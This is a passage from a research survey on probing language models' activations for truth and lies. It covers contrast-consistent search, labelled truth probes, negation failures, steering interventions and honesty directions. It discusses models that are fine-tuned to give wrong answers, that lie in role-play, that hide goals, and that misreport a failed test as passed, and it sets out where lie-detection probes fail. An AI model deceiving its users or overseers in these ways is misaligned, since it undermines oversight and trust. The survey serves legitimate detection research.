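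Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid human labels because people make mistakes and may not know the answers to hard questions. A probe trained on human labels may learn to predict what people believe rather than what is true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses a logical constraint instead. If "yes" is the true answer to a question, then "no" is false, so a probe for truth must give the two answers opposite scores. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would fit this pattern.

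The method starts from contrast pairs. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", run both through the model and record the activations h⁺ and h⁻. One text is true and the other false, but they also end in different words. A probe could therefore meet the requirement of opposite scores by giving every "Yes" text a high score and every "No" text a low one, whichever answer is true.

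To prevent this, the researchers normalise the two groups separately. They subtract the average "Yes" activation μ⁺ from every h⁺ and the average "No" activation μ⁻ from every h⁻. (They also rescale the activations, but this matters less.) Here are two of their example questions with invented activations, in which the first number depends on the ending and the second on truth:

| Text | True? | Activation | Average for that ending | After subtraction | Probability |
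|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | yes | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.98 |
| Are cats mammals? No | no | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0.02 |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | no | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | (0, −1) | 0.02 |
| Is 22+59=237? No | yes | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.98 |

After subtraction the first number is always zero, so a probe can no longer use the ending. The last column gives the output of a logistic probe with weights (0, 4) and no constant.

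Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" texts are true. CCS trains the probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is zero. A probe can satisfy either one alone without learning anything, as the first two rows here show:

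| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe can avoid the consistency penalty by always outputting 0.5, or the confidence penalty by always outputting 0. The total penalty is low only when the probe gives one answer in each pair a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

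For a new question, Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the third row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is yes. The fourth row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer, because the losses don't determine which side of the probe's boundary means "true". To choose a side, they compared both options with the correct answers and kept the more accurate one. Their evaluation therefore used labels, but only to make one binary choice for each test set. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using a statement that must be false, such as the claim that two statements with opposite truth values are both true.

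### What CCS recovered

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense, with about nine phrasings of the question per dataset. They compared it with calibrated zero-shot answering, which chose between the two possible answers by the probabilities the model gave them, with the threshold set so that each was chosen half the time. They also trained a logistic regression with labels on the same contrast pairs, as a ceiling. The averages leave out one model, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets.

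CCS, which used no labels, was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the model's calibrated zero-shot answers and 83.7% for the labelled probe. The gap between the two probes shows that CCS missed a good deal of the information that a linear probe could extract. Its accuracy varied less with the phrasing of the prompt than that of the zero-shot answers, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1.

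The average gain of four points depends heavily on T5, and without that model it is less than two points. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot answers by 12.7 points on T5 and by 5.7 on GPT-J, but by only about two each on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, and it was two points worse on RoBERTa.

To test whether CCS would keep working when a model gives false answers, the researchers put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result bears most directly on the purpose of CCS, but the evidence is weak. The prefix barely lowered the accuracy of the other models' answers, so they provided little test of CCS. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the text was unusual,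 not because the prefix encouraged false answers. CCS also did worse when it used activations from UnifiedQA's decoder instead of its encoder. Its accuracy then fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with the prefix, much as the accuracy of the model's own answers did.

Burns and colleagues say they did not test CCS on models that lie because they knew of no suitable test. They also tried a simpler method that takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and applies PCA, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with word pairs. It reached 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS, without using a consistency or confidence loss. This was an early sign that most of CCS's success came from the contrast pairs.

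### Banana and shed

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS losses do not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and write z = 1 if the question has the property and z = 0 if it doesn't. Now let a probe output p⁺ = z and p⁻ = 1 − z. Its losses are

consistency loss = [z − (1 − (1 − z))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(z, 1 − z)² = 0

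because one of z and 1 − z is always zero. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is z, whatever the truth. A second theorem starts from any trained probe. On any set of questions, one can replace both p⁺ and p⁻ with one minus their value. This reverses the probe's answers to those questions without changing its loss, so every possible pattern of answers is available at the same loss.

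The second theorem needs a small correction to the original confidence loss, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. A probe that always outputs 0.4 has a total loss of 0.20, while one that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, although neither has learned anything. Farquhar and colleagues also used a symmetric version in their experiments.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can take these forms or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Both texts in a pair got the same word, which had no connection with the review. Ravichander and colleagues had done something similar in 2020, inserting the letter c into a random half of their strings, but Farquhar and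 colleagues do not cite them.

CCS identified positive and negative reviews well without the added words, but its accuracy fell to chance (50%) when they were present. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. PCA and another unsupervised method, which sorts activations into two clusters, also distinguished the random words. The results were less clear on other datasets and models, and the added words had less effect on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

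More realistic distractions also misled the probes. When the prompt included a random opinion from a character called Alice ("Alice thinks it is positive"), the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The instruction-trained T5 was again more robust, and the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the effect was as clear. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving the wrong answer about companies, but did not include her opinion of the text. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies and correct answers for other topics.

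These results don't prove that the probes detected Alice's beliefs. The researchers point out that a probe could give the same answers in the opinion test by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text. In either case, the probe would not be detecting the model's own judgment.

Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have this problem too. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures or famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs will be about as consistent as the model's own, so adding more rules of logic to the loss may not help. Burns had suggested in 2022 that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, which researchers could list and examine one by one. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be too many,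 though neither they nor Burns has counted them.

### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

The "Quirky" paper appeared in December 2023, the same month as Farquhar and colleagues' paper. In it, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. The wrong answers followed a rule. On addition problems, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained Bob. The researchers could then run a test that Burns and colleagues had lacked, checking whether a probe's predictions matched the truth or the model's output when the two differed.

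In the most demanding test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They reported each result as a share of a gap:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, which averaged an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth. The ceiling was a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts, at 0.87. These are the averages over all models and datasets:

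| Probe | Trained on | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 0.68 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions, without labels | 0.54 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, without labels | 0.54 |
| CCS | All questions, without labels | 0.15 |
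| PCA on contrast pairs | All questions, without labels | 0.36 |

This is encouraging for probing in general, because the models still represented the correct answer when they gave the wrong one. A probe trained without any wrong answers could recover the correct answer on harder questions. Probes on the middle layers tended to match the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

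Mallen and colleagues' results are much less encouraging for CCS. Unsupervised methods are meant to let researchers train on questions nobody can label, such as Bob's hard ones, but adding those questions made both unsupervised methods much worse. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest a possible reason, since a mixture of Alice's and Bob's questions has a prominent feature unrelated to truth, the name. CCS was also sensitive to phrasing. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with one prompt format and none with a mixture of ten or more, while labelled logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

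One advantage of CCS was that if it worked well on Alice's questions, it nearly always worked on Bob's too, whereas a labelled probe could be accurate on Alice's questions but follow the wrong answers on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest designing labelled probes to transfer as consistently as CCS did.

Their models are a fairly easy test of whether probes can catch a dishonest system. Fine-tuning taught each model a simple error that depends on a name, and put little pressure on it to hide or discard what it already knew. A model that had learned over long training to mislead people might store the truth in a different form, or might not compute it at all.

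### Normalising within clusters

In the banana experiment, both texts of a pair contain the same word. One would expect its effect to cancel out when a probe compares them. Laurito and colleagues explain why it doesn't. A model may represent combinations of features as well as single ones, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" endings can itself depend on which word follows. Suppose one entry of the activation has these invented values:

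| Random word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | "Positive" after subtraction | "Negative" after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages over the whole dataset are 1.5 for "positive" texts and −1.5 for "negative" ones. Subtracting them takes too little from the banana prompts and too much from the shed prompts. The remainder has opposite signs within each pair, as a truth feature should, but it depends only on the random word. CCS can use it to reach a low loss.

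If the researchers subtracted separate averages for banana and shed prompts, all four remainders would be zero. They can't do this directly because in practice nobody knows what the distracting feature is. Laurito and colleagues instead average the two activations in each pair, group similar averages with a clustering algorithm, and normalise each cluster separately. Truth should survive because each pair contains one true and one false text, and averaging them cancels the difference. They assume that truth leaves no trace in the average, and say this needs further study.

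They repeated Farquhar and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B and reported these accuracies on held-out reviews:

| Distraction | Method | Normalised over whole dataset | Normalised by cluster | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

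Clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. The labelled probe shows that the review's sentiment was easy to read throughout, so the unsupervised methods still had access to it but failed to select it. Laurito and colleagues also found Alice's opinion less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had. They could not reproduce the experiment about companies on three models, where CCS remained accurate with or without clustering.

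Their clustering method does not help when the prompt changes the result. On statements about common misconceptions, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt described a careful Professor Smith. Clustering left these figures almost unchanged, at 65% and 76%. Laurito and colleagues take this to mean that the prompt changes the quality of the model's knowledge, because the model may be simulating a better-informed speaker. But a probe trained with labels scored 81% with both prompts, so the truth was about equally readable either way. The professor prompt may only have made it more prominent.

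In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use unlabelled pairs for a different purpose. They take the truth direction from labelled examples and use the unlabelled pairs to find what to remove from it. They give a model the same question and proposed answer under different instructions, such as to reply "Yes" or "No" in one case and "A" or "B" in the other. Because the question and answer stay the same, the differences in activation reflect the instruction. These differences lie mostly along a few directions, with a median of eight, which they remove from the probe's weights.

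Across several models and question sets, a probe trained on "Is the proposed answer correct?" had an average AUROC of 0.815. When Jang and colleagues changed the last word to "incorrect", the AUROC fell to 0.650, but removing the directions raised it to 0.802. This design avoids Farquhar and colleagues' objection because labels decide which feature counts as truth, but it requires people who know the right answers. The paper cites Hewitt and Liang, *Amnesic Probing* and Ravfogel and colleagues' projection method alongside Burns and Farquhar, a sign that the two literatures have begun to connect.

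## 2023 to 2025: probes trained on true and false statements

Other researchers trained probes on statements labelled true or false, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". Labels ensure that the probe is trained to predict truth, which Contrast-Consistent Search could not guarantee, but people can label only statements they can check. The probe is useful for statements people can't check only if it also works on statements unlike those it was trained on. Most of the dispute since 2023 has been over how far probes generalize in this way.

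### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they wrote true statements from rows of a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by substituting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

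Their probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is an MLP with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It reads the activation of one layer after the language model has processed the statement. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, for each topic in turn. These are the average accuracies in percent for two models with 32 layers:

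| Layer | OPT-6.7b | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2 | 83.0 |
| 20 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| 24 | 68.9 | 76.2 |
| 28 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 71.1 |

Three baselines all scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same classifier on BERT's vectors scored 54.3%. Showing OPT a few labelled statements and asking for the next label gave 53.7%. Comparing how probable OPT found a statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" gave 55.9%. OPT's activations therefore contained information about truth that the last two methods did not reveal.

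SAPLMA is the kind of probe that Hewitt and Liang had found least selective. Its first layer has about a million weights, as many as the MLP that learned 93% of their random labels. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels, the probe reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, against 86.4% with the real labels. They concluded that it lacked the capacity to overfit completely. But they trained it for only five passes through the data, so the low figure may reflect short training more than limited capacity.

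Testing on a held-out topic checks whether the probe only learned particular facts from its labels. A probe that had learned only which cities are in which countries would fail on statements about animals, so SAPLMA must have found something more general. The test does not show whether the language model had already judged the statement or the probe worked out an answer from other features. It also does not rule out a feature that accompanies truth in all six topics, such as whether the two things a statement links are associated with each other, which matches the statement's truth in nearly all cases here.

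SAPLMA did worse on text the model had written itself. On 245 factual sentences generated by OPT, its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Its best accuracy rose to 71% after the researchers used some of those sentences to choose a higher threshold.

### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt SAPLMA on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and simply negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained ten probes for each test and kept the best, which should have made the results look better.

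The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on ordinary scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated ones. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been about 50% accurate. The lower scores show that the probes had learned a feature that often gave the wrong answer on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, which raised accuracy on negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

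They chose negation because, in formal models of belief, anyone who gives a claim a probability of 0.9 should give its denial 0.1. A probe that rates both as probably true is not measuring anything that behaves like a belief.

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably fix this particular fault, but they think the difficulty is general. A probe trained on labeled statements can learn any feature that matches the labels. On simple facts, whether a statement is widely believed or easy to verify would match the labels as well as whether it is true. There is also no independent way to check what a model believes. Its statements about itself are more generated text, which anything in the prompt can influence, and it provides none of the other evidence that people do, such as how they invest their money.

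Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as an open empirical question, because a system may need to keep track of what is true to do something else well.

### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, replied with simpler, less ambiguous statements and a simpler probe. They took the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and that of the false ones, μ⁻, and used the difference as the truth direction:

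θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe scores a statement as θ · h, where θ is the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones, and h is the statement's activation after subtracting the average over the whole dataset. The probe needs no iterative training, and Marks and Tegmark argue that it can come closer than logistic regression to the direction that the model uses. If the truth direction overlaps with the direction of an unrelated feature, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the interference, because it looks for the boundary that best separates the classes. The difference in averages does not tilt if the other feature is equally common among true and false statements.

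To decide where to probe, they gave LLaMA-2 models a statement followed by "This statement is:" and swapped activations between a true and a false version, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Activations at the end of the statement, on its last word and full stop, were among those that affected the answer, so they took the probes' input from there.

A truth probe might instead detect how likely the text is. The probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 assigned to plain statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to tell likely from unlikely continuations of nonfactual text, and it did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements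 tend to be false. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides likelihood.

In the larger models, probes transferred well between topics. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, half using "larger than" and half "smaller than", were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Training on both a kind of statement and its opposite generally helped. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two kinds shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract features.

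### Truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement about topic i as

h = μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ_i is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but the reverse for negated ones.

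This example uses invented directions, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and sets the topic average to zero. The table compares two mass-mean probes, one trained on the first two statements and the other on all four.

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score after training on affirmatives | Score after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | no | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
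| Paris is not in Spain | yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe's direction is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It classifies the affirmative statements correctly but both negated ones incorrectly, because it relies mainly on the second number in each activation, which is positive whenever the statement pairs Paris with France, with or without "not". With all four statements in training, the second number averages out, the direction becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four correctly.

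The same calculation works for any pair of directions. The affirmative probe points along t_G + t_P, and a true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P from its topic average. Apart from a constant factor, its score is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe transfers to negated statements when t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance on them when the two are equally long, and gives inverted answers when t_P is longer.

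All three cases seem to occur within one model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on other affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so nearly every false statement scored above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen for a similar model, each accounted for about 33%. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in a LLaMA-2 model. The direction separating true from false affirmative statements was opposite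 to the one for negated statements in early layers, at right angles to it further on, and aligned with it later.

The choice of layer cannot explain every case, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last few of 60 layers. The model's training may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers two recent base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A probe trained on simple statements scored false negated statements higher than true ones, by an average of 1.28 and 1.43 standard deviations. It had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country in a statement belong together. The base models answered "False" to almost every negated statement, though other probes could read the correct answers from their activations. Fine-tuning on example answers corrected the models' answers.

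Bürger and colleagues also built a detector that scores a statement along t_G and uses a separate direction for polarity to adjust the threshold. On unseen topics it was 93.9% accurate, slightly below the 94.6% of ordinary logistic regression trained on the same affirmative and negated statements, so most of the improvement over SAPLMA on negated statements seems to come from the training data. The detector outperformed logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on lies that a model told in role-play, where it was 94% accurate compared with 79% for logistic regression.

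Bürger and colleagues use "universal" in their title to mean that they found the two directions in several families of models. The two directions do not contain all the information about whether a statement is true. After removing both from the activations, they could still train a probe to separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not work on other topics.

### Changing what the model answers

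None of these accuracies shows that a model uses the direction a probe finds. *Inference-Time Intervention*, the 2023 paper that Wattenberg and Viégas wrote with Kenneth Li and others, tested this by changing the activations while the model was answering. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which collect information from earlier tokens separately. The researchers trained a linear probe on each head's output to distinguish true from false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each at every new token:

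h′ = h + ασθ

Here θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength of the shift. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the truthfulness score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. A stronger shift made the answers less helpful, so the researchers had to balance truthfulness against helpfulness.

This is the kind of causal evidence that Giulianelli and colleagues had obtained for grammatical number. But the directions and the test questions came from the same benchmark, and a direction that steers a model away from popular misconceptions may not represent truth in general.

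Marks and Tegmark therefore took their directions from one kind of statement and tested them on another. They shifted the activations of statements about Spanish words, then measured how far the model's answer moved between TRUE and FALSE. Let D be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. For false statements, the effect of adding the truth direction is

effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

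An effect of 0 means that the answers did not change, and an effect of 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. The calculation for true statements is the mirror image. These are some of the results for the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters:

| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
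|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities, with negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, the mass-mean direction had much larger effects than the other two, although all three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy. So two probes can be similarly accurate and still differ greatly in how much their directions affect the output. In the larger model, the difference in effects was smaller and sometimes reversed.

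The last row complicates the causal claim. Its direction came from text without any facts, yet it moved the 13-billion-parameter model most of the way from FALSE to TRUE. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish dataset, so shifting the model towards plausible text may work nearly as well as shifting it towards truth. Marks and Tegmark mention this correlation as a possible explanation but leave open why the direction was so effective. Negated statements would have made a better test, because truth and probability are negatively correlated for them.

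### Plausible falsehoods and the model's own answers

SAPLMA's false statements include some that a language model would be unlikely to write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first reproduced the original results closely, then made the task harder. They made false statements by drawing wrong values to which the language model assigned about the same probability as the right one. They also dropped facts when the model assigned a low probability to the true version, which suggested that it had not learned them.

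For Llama 2 7B at layer 16, average accuracy on the five topics taken from tables fell from 83% to 74%, and accuracy on animals fell from 79% to 58%. Training on the harder statements raised the average only to 77%. The probe still did far better than chance on false statements that the model found plausible, which supports Marks and Tegmark's conclusion that these probes detect more than likelihood.

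The results were much worse on the models' own answers. Servedio and colleagues asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept those it got right about half the time, as graded by GPT-4o mini. SAPLMA, trained and tested on these answers, averaged 59% on Llama 2 and 58% on OPT at the best layers, and adjusting the threshold did not help.

They describe this as partly contradicting Azaria and Mitchell. But Azaria and Mitchell's original accuracy on OPT's own sentences was about as low before they changed the threshold. The choice of questions also made the test unusually hard. A model that is right half the time may be uncertain of the answer, so there may be no clear judgment for a probe to find. This matters for catching factual errors, because a model is likely to make many of them when it is unsure.

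### How far truth directions generalise

*Truth is Universal* left open whether other kinds of statement would need other directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes transfer well across simple logical changes to statements but less well to question answering. It was unclear whether the drop came from unfamiliar subjects, ambiguous questions or the difficulty of the task. Poulis and colleagues isolated the effect of difficulty by keeping the subject fixed. All their factual statements are about which country a city is in, but some require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five.

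A probe trained on statements about a single city transferred well to negations and to two statements joined by "and", but poorly to counting. A probe trained to count with lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about the right answer, but not along the direction that worked for simpler statements. Performance declined similarly in arithmetic, where probes worked well on equations with one operation, but a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

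On the hardest tasks, the model may not have worked out the answer by the time the probe read its activation. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes' outputs with what the models would have answered, so they cannot distinguish this possibility from a failure of the probe. Their harder statements are also longer, and they tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The wording of the prompt affected results even for simple facts. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question, and probes trained on plain statements then did much worse at some layers. The question also helped some probes generalize. For probes trained on one-step arithmetic, it raised the AUROC on true and false statements about cities from 0.96 to 1.0.

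In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty, testing Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But they did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

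Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has a range of truth directions, from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them. The good transfer among the five kinds of truth supports the existence of a fairly general direction. The probe trained on everything is weaker evidence, because a sum of several narrow directions could also work on every dataset used in training. A better test would leave the cases of agreeing with the user out of training and check whether the combined probe still caught them.

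They found that one measure of similarity between two probes, with weights w_A and w_B, predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98):

similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Σ is the covariance of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. The ordinary angle between the weights predicts transfer much less well (R² = 0.56), because it also counts directions in which the activations hardly vary. The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained in the test domain and is nearly perfect there, another probe whose scores closely match will be accurate too. The close fit therefore confirms that ordinary angles between probes can mislead, but does little to explain why some kinds of truth share a direction.

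When Ying and colleagues shifted activations along the narrow directions, the model's confidence in correct answers rose relative to wrong ones, but shifting along the most general direction made performance slightly worse. The direction that works best as an all-purpose detector may therefore have little influence on how the model chooses its answers.

Role-play raises the question of whether a probe detects what the model or its character treats as true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to answer as characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and checked 8,916 responses by hand. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. The researchers include Bürger, who had reported 94% accuracy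 on role-played lies two years earlier. They describe such detectors as "far from reliable" and call for training data that separates truth from the features that usually accompany it.

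## 2023 to 2026: probes for deception

A truth probe classifies statements as true or false. This is not enough to detect dishonesty, because a model can say something false without lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. In everyday usage, a lie usually also requires an intent to deceive.

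A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may be lying, mistaken, or repeating a trained answer. It is lying if it would name Canberra when asked neutrally but says Sydney because a prompt told it to mislead the user. It is mistaken if it represents Sydney as the capital. If it was fine-tuned to answer "Sydney", it may produce the word without representing whether the answer is true.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, drop the requirement that the statement be false and look for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes to be false. If a model wrongly believed that Sydney was Australia's capital and answered "Canberra" to mislead someone, that answer would be a knowing falsehood. Neither definition covers a misleading statement that the model believes to be true.

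Hollinsworth and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of falsehood. They call a falsehood contextual if anyone who reads the transcript can see it, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed. If a model falsely denies having a hidden goal, they call the falsehood introspective, because a reader would need to know whether the model has that goal. Probes would be most valuable for introspective falsehoods, since no monitor that reads only the text can catch them reliably.

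### An honesty direction from two instructions

Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, treat truthfulness as a concept that a model can apply to a statement, and honesty as a function, something the model does while it writes. To find a direction for honesty, they compare the same text under two instructions:

1. Take questions and responses from an ordinary dataset for training chat models.
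2. Place each response after an instruction to be honest, and again after an instruction to be dishonest.
3. Cut the response off after each token in turn, and record the activation at the last token under both instructions.
4. Subtract one activation from the other, reversing the sign of every second difference.
5. Use PCA to find the direction along which these differences vary most.

The result is called a reading vector, v, and a new activation h gets the score v · h. Typically, 5 to 128 examples are enough.

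Reversing the signs matters because PCA normally subtracts the average first. Suppose honesty accounts for the first number in each activation, and the differences are (4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves only zeros in the first position, so PCA would pick the second. Reversing the second and fourth differences gives (4, 1), (−4, 1), (4, 1) and (−4, 1). The average is now (0, 1), and subtracting it leaves variation only in the first position, so PCA picks the first.

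The response is word for word the same under both instructions, so the model tells no lies in the training data. The method finds whatever distinguishes the activations under the two instructions, which could be a general representation of honesty or a trace of the instruction. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reading a direction establishes only a correlation, and they recommend further experiments that stimulate the direction, remove it, and restore it after removal.

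Their truthfulness direction, which they found by prompting models about the amount of truthfulness in a text, chose the right answer on TruthfulQA 57% to 61% of the time on average across three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, depending on the examples used to find it. Picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability was right 32% of the time. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 test by Levy found that classifiers built with the honesty method caught most dishonest text but also flagged much that was harmless. The classifiers seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

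### Probes on backdoored models

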